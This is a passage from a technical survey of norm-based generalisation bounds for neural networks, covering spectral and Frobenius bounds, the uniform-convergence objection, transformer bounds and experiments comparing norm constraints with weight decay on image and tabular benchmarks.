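The first part is the layer-product bound on the Lipschitz constant, divided by the margin. The correction term is

T = [ Σ (‖Wi − Mi‖₂,₁ / σ1(Wi))^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

where the sum runs over the layers. The (2,1)-norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows. For the diagonal matrix with entries 4, 2 and 1 it is 7, against a Frobenius norm of 4.58. For a matrix with h rows it lies between the Frobenius norm and √h times the Frobenius norm, and reaches the upper end when all rows are equally long.

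The reference matrices Mi can be any matrices that don't depend on the training data. With Mi = 0, T measures the size of the weights. For residual networks, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix, so that a layer which barely changes its input counts as simple. Setting Mi to the random starting weights makes T measure how far training has moved each layer. The choice of Mi affects only T, and the product still uses the full spectral norms.

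The proof replaces each weight matrix with the nearest entry in a finite list and counts how long the lists must be for a given accuracy. An error at one layer can grow by at most a factor of the spectral norm at each later layer, so the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The bound divides this product by the margin γ because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every score, every margin and the norm product without changing any prediction.

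Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by adding noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the average error of a randomised predictor by how far its distribution lies from one fixed before training. The argument has three steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every weight. If Ui is the noise in layer i, and its spectral norm is at most 1/L of the layer's own, the network's output changes by at most e × B × σ1(W1) × … × σ1(WL) × Σ σ1(Ui)/σ1(Wi), where e ≈ 2.718.
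2. Make the noise as large as possible while keeping every score within γ/4 of its original value. A smaller norm product or a larger margin allows more noise.
3. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem with a starting distribution centred on zero. The cost is the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance.

This resembles the coding argument for weight decay, since weights that tolerate more noise need fewer digits to describe them. The gap is at most of order

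(B / γ√m) × σ1(W1) × … × σ1(WL) × √(L² h ln(Lh) × sum of the layers' stable ranks)

Stable ranks appear in the bound because step 3 introduces squared Frobenius norms and step 2 divides them by squared spectral norms. The bound is one of the results that led Sanyal and colleagues to control stable rank as well as spectral norm. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the (2,1)-norm bound is always at least as good as theirs, because the sum of the row lengths never exceeds √h times the Frobenius norm. Their proof is simpler, though, and others still build on it. For example, *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the same product of spectral norms.

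### Why a spectral bound alone is not enough

In both results, capping the spectral norms controls the product but leaves a second factor that can grow with the width. An orthogonal matrix of width 1,000 has spectral norm 1, but its stable rank is 1,000 and its (2,1)-norm is also 1,000. A better proof might conceivably remove the second factor. Golowich and colleagues showed that it cannot in general. For networks with only spectral limits cj, the worst-case complexity is at least of order

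√h × B × c1 × … × cL / (γ√m)

The same lower bound has no √h factor when the limits are on Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms. At a width of h = 1,000, that factor is about 32.

Their lower bound had gaps. For more than one layer, it needed an activation that acts on whole vectors, unlike ReLU, and it concerned complexity and not the number of examples that learning requires. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed both gaps for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They count the points that a class can shatter, meaning that for every possible labelling of the points, some network in the class gets all the labels right with margin ε. Let the hidden weights have spectral norm at most c and the output weights length at most b. If the inputs have enough dimensions, ReLU networks of width h can shatter a number of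 points proportional to

(b × c × B)² × h / ε²

Learning to accuracy ε for arbitrary data needs at least about that many examples, so the requirement grows in proportion to the width.

Without the activation, the network would be a linear predictor of norm at most bc, and its width would be irrelevant. Vardi and colleagues explain the difference the activation makes with an h × h matrix whose entries are randomly +1/√h or −1/√h. Its spectral norm is about 2 at any width, because the random signs keep the rows from aligning. Taking the absolute value of each entry, which a pair of ReLUs can do, makes every entry 1/√h and raises the spectral norm to √h, which is 100 for h = 10,000.

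The effect appears in a network that uses this matrix as its hidden weights. The network receives h input vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and every output weight is 1/√h. With the absolute value as activation, it outputs exactly 1 on all 10,000 inputs. Without an activation, no output weights of length 1 could achieve a root-mean-square output above about 0.02.

The Frobenius norm can't jump in this way. An activation that is 1-Lipschitz and sends 0 to 0 never moves an entry further from zero, so it can't increase a matrix's Frobenius norm. In the example, that norm is √h both before and after. Vardi and colleagues prove that if the hidden weights have Frobenius norm at most c, about (bcB/ε)² examples suffice at any width, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof covers any Lipschitz activation that sends 0 to 0, while the peeling argument above needs ReLU's scaling property.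 In a ReLU network, one layer can be scaled up and the other down without changing the output, so weight decay in effect penalises the same product of the two layers' norms.

### Exceptions and mixed limits

The lower bound depends on the sharp corner of ReLU at zero, so it does not apply to activations that are smooth enough. Vardi and colleagues show that if the activation has a power series a1z + a2z² + …, a spectral limit c suffices, and the number of examples needed grows with the square of the sum |a1|z + |a2|z² + … at z = cB. GELU has such a series, and so does a smoothed ReLU with a sharpness parameter r. The sum can be very large, though. For the smoothed ReLU with cB = 1, they estimate it at about 2 for r = 1 and about 13,700 for r = 3.

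Some convolutional layers are a second exception. With a single filter and a linear output layer, the spectral norm of the full matrix is at least the Euclidean norm of the filter, so capping it also caps the filter's few weights. The number of training examples needed then grows with the number of patches that contain a given pixel, rather than with the total number of patches. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel is in at most 9 patches. If the network takes the maximum over all patches instead of using a linear output layer, the number of examples needed also includes a factor of the logarithm of the number of patches, which Vardi and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

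For deep networks with ordinary Lipschitz activations, Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, found that a Frobenius limit on the first layer is enough if the other layers have spectral limits. Let F be the Frobenius limit on the first layer and K the product of the other layers' spectral limits. A matrix with Frobenius norm F has at most F²/ε² singular values above ε, so a matrix of that rank approximates it well. The rest of the network then acts on only F²/ε² numbers, and it is K-Lipschitz, which limits how complicated it can be. Neither the depth nor the width matters. For inputs of length at most 1, the number of examples that suffices is

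(KF/ε)^(constant × K²F²/ε²)

Under the mixed limit, a finite number of examples is enough, but if K = F = 1, ε = 0.1 and the constant were 1, the bound on that number would be 10^100, more than anyone could collect. Magen and Shamir also show that exponentially many examples can be needed when the rest of the network may be any Lipschitz function.

### How loose the bounds are

The bounds for deep networks are also far too loose to be useful. For example, a network might start training with five 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians of variance 1/1,000, a common initialisation. Each matrix has a Frobenius norm of about √1,000 ≈ 31.6, so the product of the five norms is about 3 × 10^7. Each also has a spectral norm of about 2, a stable rank of about 250 and a (2,1)-norm of about 1,000. The table uses m = 50,000 examples, so √m ≈ 224. It sets B and γ to 1 and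 the reference matrices to zero, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Value before dividing by √m | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius product with 2^L | 1.0 × 10^9 | 4,500,000 |
| Frobenius product with √L | 7.1 × 10^7 | 316,000 |
| Spectral product with (2,1)-norms | 179,000 | 800 |
| Spectral product with stable ranks | 179,000 | 800 |
| Number of weights and layers | 5,000 | 22 |

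Every figure in the last column exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, so none of them is useful as a guarantee. The two spectral bounds agree because the rows of the weight matrices all have about the same length. The last row has the smallest of the five figures. It uses the classical bound for ReLU networks, which Neyshabur and colleagues give as Lh/√m and which ignores the size of the weights. Khromov and Singh found that training without a norm limit tends to increase the norm-based figures.

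Capping the norms lowers these figures only if the margins don't shrink as much. If every Frobenius norm is at most 1, the complexity bound for five layers is 3.6/224 ≈ 0.016, divided by γ. But a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with Frobenius norm 1 and equal singular values shortens every input by a factor of 32, and five of them shorten it by a factor of 3 × 10^7. The margins shrink by the same factor, so dividing by γ makes the bound large again. Only matrices close to rank 1 can meet the cap without greatly shortening every input. A spectral cap of 1 allows orthogonal matrices, which preserve every input's length, but the spectral bound for five of them is about 50. A cap improves the guarantee when it leads training to a network with a higher ratio of margin to norm product, which scaling the weights down doesn't change.

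*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) bases its bound on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, instead of the product of layer norms. If the Jacobian's spectral norm is small near the training points, the decision boundary stays at some distance from each of them, so test inputs close to a training point get the same label. The bound depends on how many balls, with a radius of half that distance, it takes to cover all possible inputs, and not on depth or width. That number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.5 if covering the data takes 2^10 balls and about 17 if it takes 2^20. The result supports norm bounds less directly, because capping each layer's norm limits the slope everywhere, often by far more than is needed near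 the data.

### The objection to uniform convergence

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that the bounds can get worse with more data, which is harder to attribute to crude constants than looseness alone. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST with a batch size of 1, stopping when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

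They then proved that in some cases no uniform convergence bound can work, however cleverly one narrows the class. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two kinds of input. A few coordinates carry the signal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32, and D is much larger than m. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The resulting scores, multiplied by the correct label, are:

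- on a training example, about 4 from the signal and 32 from the example's own noise, so 36
- on a new example, about 4 from the signal and close to 0 from the noise, so 4
- on a training example with its noise reversed, about 4 − 32 = −28

The classifier gets nearly every new example right and every noise-reversed training example wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the noise-reversed examples are just as likely a training set as the originals. A uniform convergence bound must therefore also hold for this classifier on the noise-reversed set, where its training error is 1 and its true error is almost 0. So the bound can't be much below 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training finds and that generalise well.

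Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every moved point, although its error on random test points fell as the training set grew. They conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points.

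They add that their results don't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. A norm bound removes one cause of the problem, because the norm product can no longer grow with the training set. Whether the guarantee then improves with more data depends on whether the network can maintain its margins while its norms are capped. In their linear example a cap would not help, because scaling the weights down leaves every prediction unchanged, and the learned weights already point in almost the same direction as the smallest weight vector that fits the data.

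A norm limit can also guarantee learning without uniform convergence. Magen and Shamir study linear predictors with several outputs and a convex K-Lipschitz loss, where the weight matrix must stay within Frobenius distance F of a reference matrix and the inputs have length at most 1. Stochastic gradient descent gets within ε of the best possible expected loss with F²K²/ε² examples, whatever the size of the matrix. This guarantee holds even for some small nonzero reference matrices where uniform convergence fails completely, because the proof uses the Frobenius limit to analyse the training algorithm and does not need to cover every matrix in the class.

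Vardi and colleagues make a more modest case for norm-based bounds, as a way to find out which preferences could help a network generalise, whether or not uniform convergence formally holds in a given case. For linear predictors, the bounds depend on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of weights, and preferring short vectors often helps in practice. On this reading, the results for networks favour limiting the Frobenius norm, with or without a spectral limit, over limiting the spectral norm alone. This is a reason to try a Frobenius limit first, but the results do not predict the test error or the best value of c.

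### Bounds for transformers

Recent work extends these bounds to transformers, the networks behind current language models. An earlier bound by Edelman and colleagues contains a factor C^L, where C depends on the layers' spectral norms and L is the number of blocks. With C = 2 and twelve blocks, this factor is 4,096. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce it by measuring each weight matrix in whichever way suits its singular values.

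The bound measures each weight matrix by the sum σ1^p + σ2^p + … over its singular values, with p between 0 and 2. At p = 2 this is the squared Frobenius norm, and at p = 0 it is the rank. The proof splits the matrix at a threshold on its singular values. The sum limits how many can lie above the threshold, so that part has low rank, and the remainder has a small Frobenius norm. The proof counts the possibilities for the two parts separately and uses the threshold that balances the two counts. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so one can pick the best p for each matrix after training.

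The table compares the leading factors in the bounds on the generalisation gap when every weight matrix is N × N and has a bounded spectral norm. Each bound is its leading factor divided by the square root of the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors.

| Further limit on each matrix | Earlier bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most F | F × C^L × L^1.5 × N^0.5 | F^0.5 × C^(L/2) × L × N^0.75 |
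| Rank at most r | C^L × L^1.5 × (rN)^0.5 | (rLN)^0.5 |
| None | C^L × L^1.5 × N | L^0.5 × N |

The entries for the earlier bound use worst-case conversions between norms, so that bound may be tighter for particular matrices than the table suggests. In the last row, the improved bound's factor is the square root of the number of weights, up to a constant. So when the engineer limits only the spectral norms, the improved bound is essentially a parameter-counting bound, which is consistent with the lower bounds for ordinary networks.

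Sakai and Imaizumi computed versions of both factors from the weights of small published BERT models, which are language models that read text without generating it. Theirs grew more slowly with depth and width. The best choice for every matrix in every model was p = 0, partly because each attention head in these models has a rank of at most 64. The experiment therefore supports counting ranks but provides no evidence for the intermediate measures. At p = 0 the factor C^L disappears, and the leading term no longer depends on how large the weights are, as long as their spectral norms stay within the assumed limits. The theorem leaves out residual connections, multiple attention heads and the usual normalisation layers, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect its numerical values to be too large to guarantee anything.

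## What experiments show about test accuracy

Researchers measure how a norm bound affects test accuracy by training the same network with and without one, because the generalisation theorems don't predict the size of the gain or loss. Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2017 to 2021 and use small colour images. In these, a spectral bound usually raised test accuracy, by several percentage points when training images were scarce and by almost nothing when they were plentiful.

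### The spectral-norm penalty at two batch sizes

Yoshida and Miyato compared their spectral-norm penalty with weight decay, with no regulariser, and with adversarial training, which adds copies of the training images shifted in the direction that raises the loss most. They trained four image classifiers with batches of 64 images and again with 4,096. Large batches let many processors share the work, but networks trained with them tend to do worse on new data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

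| Network and dataset | Batch size | None | Weight decay | Adversarial | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.7 |
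| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty gave the highest test accuracy in all four large-batch cases, 0.8 to 2.6 points above the next-best method. With small batches, it was best in two cases and weight decay was best in the other two.

The spectral penalty's lead over weight decay with large batches may come partly from how the experiment set weight decay. Yoshida and Miyato used λ = 10⁻⁴ for every network and both batch sizes. Batches of 4,096 images gave 64 times fewer updates per pass through the data, but the learning rate was only ten times higher, so weight decay shrank the weights about 6.4 times less per pass than it did with small batches. The spectral penalty was weakened by the same factor, but its λ was a hundred times larger, so it may still have been strong enough. Using stronger weight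 decay for the large batches would have tested this explanation.

They also compared generalisation gaps, measured as the smallest difference between training and test accuracy while test accuracy was above a chosen threshold. The spectral penalty had the smallest gap in five of the eight cases. The paper describes its gap as the smallest everywhere except on STL-10, but for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches, the gap was 8.0 points with weight decay and 9.5 with the spectral penalty.

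### Hard spectral bounds on image classifiers

Gouk and colleagues first demonstrated the effect of a hard bound by fitting a curve. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 points from sin(x) + 0.2 cos(19x), a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. The ripple is a fifth as tall as the wave, but its slope reaches 3.8, while the wave's slope never exceeds 1. Networks with bounds in a middle range fitted only the wave, and those with looser bounds fitted both.

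A cap of 1 on every layer was too tight even for the sine wave, which is 1-Lipschitz. Gouk and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics of training. If the hidden units were ReLUs, as in their other networks, the cap itself is also a cause. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, where unit i has incoming weight wᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ, the slope at any point is the sum of the products vᵢwᵢ over the active units. If both weight vectors have length at most 1, the absolute values of these products sum to at most 1 over all units. The network's steepest rise and steepest fall therefore also sum to at most 1, but the sine needs slopes of both 1 and −1. With a second hidden layer, a cap of 1 still rules out a slope of 1 in one place and −1 in another.

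On real images, a 2018 preprint by Gouk and colleagues reported that a spectral bound alone raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of VGG19, a plain chain of 19 layers, from 88.39% to 88.98%. Batch norm alone gave 90.45%, and batch norm with the bound gave 93.25%. The 2021 journal version replaced these figures. It used batch norm in every network, tuned separate caps for convolutional, fully connected and batch norm layers, and averaged five runs from different starting weights. The table shows test accuracy in these networks with and without the spectral bound. The wide residual network is a residual network with extra channels in each layer.

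| Network and dataset | 2018 preprint | 2021 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90.45 → 93.25 (+2.80) | 90.43 → 92.57 (+2.14) |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 64.17 → 70.19 (+6.02) | 65.46 → 68.25 (+2.79) |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 95.33 → 95.64 (+0.31) | 95.13 → 95.32 (+0.19) |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 78.30 → 78.98 (+0.68) | 77.94 → 79.00 (+1.06) |

VGG19 still improved, though its gain on CIFAR-100 fell by more than half. Test accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs with different starting weights. The VGG19 gains are well above this variation, but the wide residual network's gain on CIFAR-10 is about the same size as the variation.

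The spectral norm wasn't clearly the best choice. Capping the largest row sum of absolute weights gave the wide residual network higher test accuracy than the spectral bound did, with 95.82% on CIFAR-10 and 79.39% on CIFAR-100. Capping the largest column sum also gave VGG19 higher accuracy than the spectral bound on CIFAR-100, with 69.59%. Adding dropout raised the accuracy of VGG19 with the spectral bound to 71.76% on CIFAR-100, the best result for that network, but lowered it from 92.57% to 91.23% on CIFAR-10.

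On Street View House Numbers, a set of over 600,000 photographed digits, the spectral bound raised accuracy by 0.04 percentage points in a VGG-style network and lowered it by the same amount in a wide residual network. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 99.29% to 99.41%, which is 12 more correct images out of 10,000.

Sedghi and colleagues clipped the exact singular values of the convolutions in a 32-layer residual network with batch norm while training it on CIFAR-10. Their caps ranged from 0.1 to 3.0:

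- without clipping, the test error was 6.2%, and the layers' norms ended between 2.5 and 2.8
- caps of 2.5 and 3.0 made little difference, since they hardly touched the weights
- a cap of 1.0 gave 5.5%
- a cap of 0.5 gave 5.3%
- a cap of 0.1 gave 6.7%

The best figure is the lowest of several test errors, so it probably understates the true error a little. But two neighbouring caps both reduced the error, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation. Sedghi and colleagues were surprised that the error with a cap of 0.1 was so close to the error without clipping. Batch norm can restore the scale that such a tight cap removes.

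They repeated the experiment without batch norm, trying all 150 combinations of five norm settings (no clipping and four caps), five learning rates, two batch sizes and three learning-rate decay schedules. Clipping improved the best result and made the error less sensitive to the other settings. Clipping also did better in a similar sweep with batch norm. This is the strongest design among the older studies because it tunes the learning rate for the baseline as well as for the clipped networks.

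They also clipped the rearranged kernel, the shortcut whose norm can be well below the layer's true norm, using five different caps. The best cap, 0.2, gave the same accuracy as exact clipping. The shortcut gives no guarantee about the layer's Lipschitz constant, so the gain in accuracy does not seem to depend on such a guarantee.

### Small training sets

Gouk and colleagues found that the bound helped most when training data were scarce. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks on subsets of the training images and tested them on the full test set. With 5,000 training images, VGG networks with bounds were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the weaker baselines, and this lead narrowed as the training set grew.

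The gains were of similar size on SINS-10, a set of 100,000 images of 96 × 96 pixels taken from ImageNet. It has ten non-overlapping parts, each with 9,000 training and 1,000 test images. An experimenter therefore gets ten independent measurements of each method and can test whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Regulariser | VGG-style network | Wide residual network |
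|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Dropout | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 63.8 | 76.9 |
| Spectral bound | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| Column-sum bound | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Row-sum bound | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| Dropout + spectral-norm penalty | 69.0 | 78.6 |
| Dropout + spectral bound | 71.2 | 77.9 |

All three bounds gave statistically significant gains on both networks, with and without dropout. The spectral-norm penalty did not improve the VGG-style network but was the best single method for the wide residual network. It also did very well when the wide residual network was trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, but its advantage over the unregularised baseline shrank with more images. The penalty can therefore match or beat a hard bound, but its effect varied more between networks than the bounds' effect did.

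A spectral bound doesn't always improve accuracy when data is scarce. Gouk and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on ten small classification datasets with numerical inputs. Compared with no regulariser, the spectral bound gave higher mean accuracy on four datasets and lower on six. The largest change was a drop from 86.2% to 83.1% on a vowel-recognition task. The row-sum bound gave the highest accuracy of all the methods on eight of the ten, including 90.9% on the vowel task. Its average rank was just over 1.5, and the next best, no regulariser, averaged just over 3.5, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

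### Limiting the stretch on real inputs

A spectral bound limits how much a layer can stretch any vector, even one that no image would produce. *MaxGain* (Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser rule that limits the stretch only of vectors that reach the layer. It defines a layer's gain on an input x as ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ and caps the largest gain in each training batch.

Suppose a layer's weight matrix has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and every input has the form (0.1, 1, 1), up to scale. The output is (0.4, 2, 1), and the gain is 2.27/1.42 = 1.6. A gain limit of 2 does not change this matrix, while a spectral bound of 2 either halves the whole matrix or clips its largest singular value to 2. If the gain limit were 1.2, the program would divide the whole matrix by 1.6/1.2 = 1.33.

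The method adds little computation because it reuses the layer inputs and outputs already computed for the gradient. Those values come from the weights before the update, so the limit holds only approximately. Still, in a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2, the gains on test images had nearly the same distribution as those on training images and never went far above 2. The method does not guarantee the limit for unusual inputs, such as images altered to fool the network.

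The gain limit alone raised VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.29% to 90.75%, about the same as batch norm alone (90.80%). The two together gave 91.76%. On Street View House Numbers, the limit raised accuracy by 0.23 percentage points and dropout raised it by 0.73. On CIFAR-100, adding the limit to a wide residual network with batch norm raised accuracy from 75.34% to 75.89%.

On SINS-10, the norm limit did not significantly improve test accuracy. A wide residual network with batch norm averaged 70.13% without the limit and 70.65% with it (p = 0.33). When dropout was also used, the averages were 74.81% without the limit and 74.80% with it (p = 0.98). The gains on CIFAR-100 are as small as the 0.52-point difference on SINS-10 and come from single runs, so they may also be due to chance.

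Gouk and colleagues suggest that either kind of limit might help because a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can lower the training loss further just by enlarging its weights, which makes every answer more confident. In their experiments on Street View House Numbers, training accuracy approached 100% and test accuracy levelled off as they raised the limit, but the test loss kept worsening because the network made its remaining mistakes with more confidence. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a norm bound may improve a classifier's probabilities without a matching gain in accuracy.

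### Frobenius bounds against weight decay

Theory favours limiting the Frobenius norm, but few experiments compare such a limit directly with weight decay. Pokutta and colleagues did so using Frank-Wolfe training, which keeps each layer's weights inside a ball without projection. They tuned the size of the ball and the strength of the weight decay, and scaled the updates so that both methods took steps of similar length. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

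| Network and dataset | No regulariser | Weight decay | Frobenius bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 93.14 | 94.01 | 94.46 |
| WideResNet28x10, CIFAR-10 | 94.44 | 95.13 | 94.58 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.82 | 77.50 | 78.88 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 71.06 | 74.89 | 73.46 |
| ResNeXt50, ImageNet | 70.15 | 76.09 | 75.77 |

The bound gave higher test accuracy than unregularised training in all five comparisons, by as much as 5.6 points on ImageNet. It gave higher accuracy than weight decay in two and lower accuracy in three, including both on ImageNet. Pokutta and colleagues describe this as matching the state of the art for weight decay, which is fair for ResNeXt50 but generous for DenseNet121 on ImageNet, where accuracy was 1.4 points lower with the bound.

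The design can't separate the effect of the bound from that of the optimiser, because the bounded networks were trained with Frank-Wolfe and the others with gradient descent. A cleaner test would train all the networks with the same optimiser and enforce the bound by projection in only some of them. A bound on the size of each weight, also trained with Frank-Wolfe, did worse than the Frobenius bound on every network, so the shape of the allowed set also matters.

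### Do smaller norms go with smaller gaps?

Some studies train networks without bounding their norms and check whether those with smaller norms generalise better. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 using plain gradient descent without regularisation, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. They tracked its excess risk (test error minus training error) and its layer-product bound.

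The excess risk and the product of the layers' spectral norms rose together during training, and both were much larger with random labels. The Euclidean norm of the weights tracked the excess risk much less closely. The product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off, but dividing it by the network's margins removed that growth.

They also plotted the distribution of the training examples' margins, each divided by the size of the inputs and by the norm factor in their bound (the product of spectral norms times the correction term). Larger normalized margins give a stronger guarantee. The margins were far higher for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and lower still for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Those for CIFAR-100 were about as low as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network did have a large test error on CIFAR-100.

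The match in the plots is limited evidence, because quantities that both grow during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other. The comparison between real and random labels is more informative, but it covers one architecture on tasks of very different difficulty. It doesn't show that, among networks trained on the same task, the one with the smallest product of norms will have the lowest test error.

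The relationship between test error and the product of the layers' spectral norms can reverse when the amount of training data changes. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, the networks with the largest products had the lowest test errors because they had trained on the most examples.

In Bartlett and colleagues' experiments, weight decay, the most common way to shrink norms, barely changed the normalised margins and had little effect on generalisation. One reason is that shrinking the weights uniformly leaves these margins unchanged, so decay can improve them only by changing the shape of the weight matrices, for instance by lowering their stable rank. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how to design a regulariser that improves these margins.

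Yoshida and Miyato instead measured sensitivity, which is how steeply the loss changes with the input. During training, sensitivity on test images rose along with the generalisation gap, while sensitivity on training images fell. They conclude that a method should reduce sensitivity at test images, and that a spectral penalty can do this because it limits sensitivity at every input.

The slope of the loss is a poor measure of the network's sensitivity. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the slope of the network's scores multiplied by the error in its predicted probabilities. That error is close to zero on training images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, which makes the slope of the loss small even where the scores are steep, but it is large on test images that the network gets wrong. The slope of the loss would therefore partly track the gap between training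 and test performance even if the network's Lipschitz constant never changed.

Yoshida and Miyato also estimated the steepest curvature of the loss for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Of the four training methods, the spectral penalty led to the sharpest minima, even though it had the best test accuracy with large batches. This goes against the expectation of some researchers that networks generalise well at flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Yoshida and Miyato suggest that a fixed disturbance has a larger effect on a network whose weights are small. If so, curvature mostly reflects the scale of the weights and is a poor guide to generalisation.

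### A comparison from 2026

Recent work on norm constraints has mostly focused on training stability and speed, but one large experiment includes relatives of the older regularisers. In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) trained 960 small fully connected networks, one for each combination of eight datasets, four activations, six regularisers and five random seeds. The datasets included digits, heartbeat recordings, review texts and tables of numbers, and some had added noise.

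The regulariser that gives the paper its name is a variant of the Frobenius penalty. It multiplies the squared length of each unit's incoming weights by the squared slope of the activation at the unit's current input, then sums over units. If every slope were 1, the sum would be the squared Frobenius norm, as in weight decay. With ReLU, the slope is 0 or 1, so the penalty includes only the incoming weights of active units. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent.

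| Regulariser | Clean datasets | Noisy datasets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREG | 77.61 | 75.19 | 76.70 |
| Dropout | 77.56 | 74.86 | 76.55 |
| Spectral normalisation | 77.11 | 75.30 | 76.43 |
| Weight decay | 77.47 | 74.55 | 76.37 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.41 | 74.61 | 76.36 |
| None | 77.39 | 74.42 | 76.27 |

Overall, the six methods were within half a point of one another. DREG's lead over weight decay was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but its leads over dropout and spectral normalisation weren't. Martnishn concludes that only the two methods that act on each layer separately beat the unregularised baseline under both conditions, but this conflicts with the table, where spectral normalisation was 0.28 points below the baseline on clean data.

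Spectral normalisation did best on the noisy datasets, where its test accuracy was 0.88 points higher than with no regulariser. This fits the idea that limiting how much a layer can stretch its input makes it harder to memorise noise. Its lower accuracy on clean data might come from scaling up layers with small norms, or from a norm of 1 being too small for the task. A bound with an adjustable cap could avoid both problems, but the sweep did not include one.

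As in the earlier studies, regularisation was useful in the sweep when data were scarce. DREG's lead over the average of the other methods was largest, at 1.29 points, on a noisy version of MNIST with 3,500 training images. On the two heartbeat datasets, with 87,553 training examples each, the lead was under 0.1 points.

### Baselines, tuning and scale

Gouk and colleagues compare the bounds with dropout, the spectral-norm penalty and no regulariser, but not with weight decay. In Pokutta and colleagues' experiments, weight decay alone added between 0.7 and 5.9 points, and the spectral bound's gains on CIFAR fall within that range. Without a direct comparison, we can't tell how much a spectral bound adds to a network that already has well-chosen weight decay. The batch norm results don't answer this question either, because weight decay works differently in networks with batch norm (see the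 section on normalisation layers).

Baselines that do appear can also be weak. In the 2018 preprint, a wide residual network trained with the spectral-norm penalty reached only 9.09% accuracy on Street View House Numbers because training failed to converge. In the journal version, it reached 98.02%, slightly above the spectral bound's 97.93%. On SINS-10, dropout raised a wide residual network's accuracy by 4.7 points in the MaxGain experiments but lowered the accuracy of a network of the same width by 0.1 points in the 2021 experiments. The gains from norm bounds in these studies are about as large as the differences between two attempts at the same baseline.

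Tuning can favour whichever method has more settings. In the journal version, an automatic search chose up to three caps for each network, using 10,000 CIFAR images held out from training. The baseline without a regulariser had nothing to tune except the settings shared by every method, such as the learning rate. If a bound changes the best learning rate, comparing methods at the same rate may make the bound look better or worse than it is. Sedghi and colleagues' sweeps address this, but only for one architecture on one dataset.

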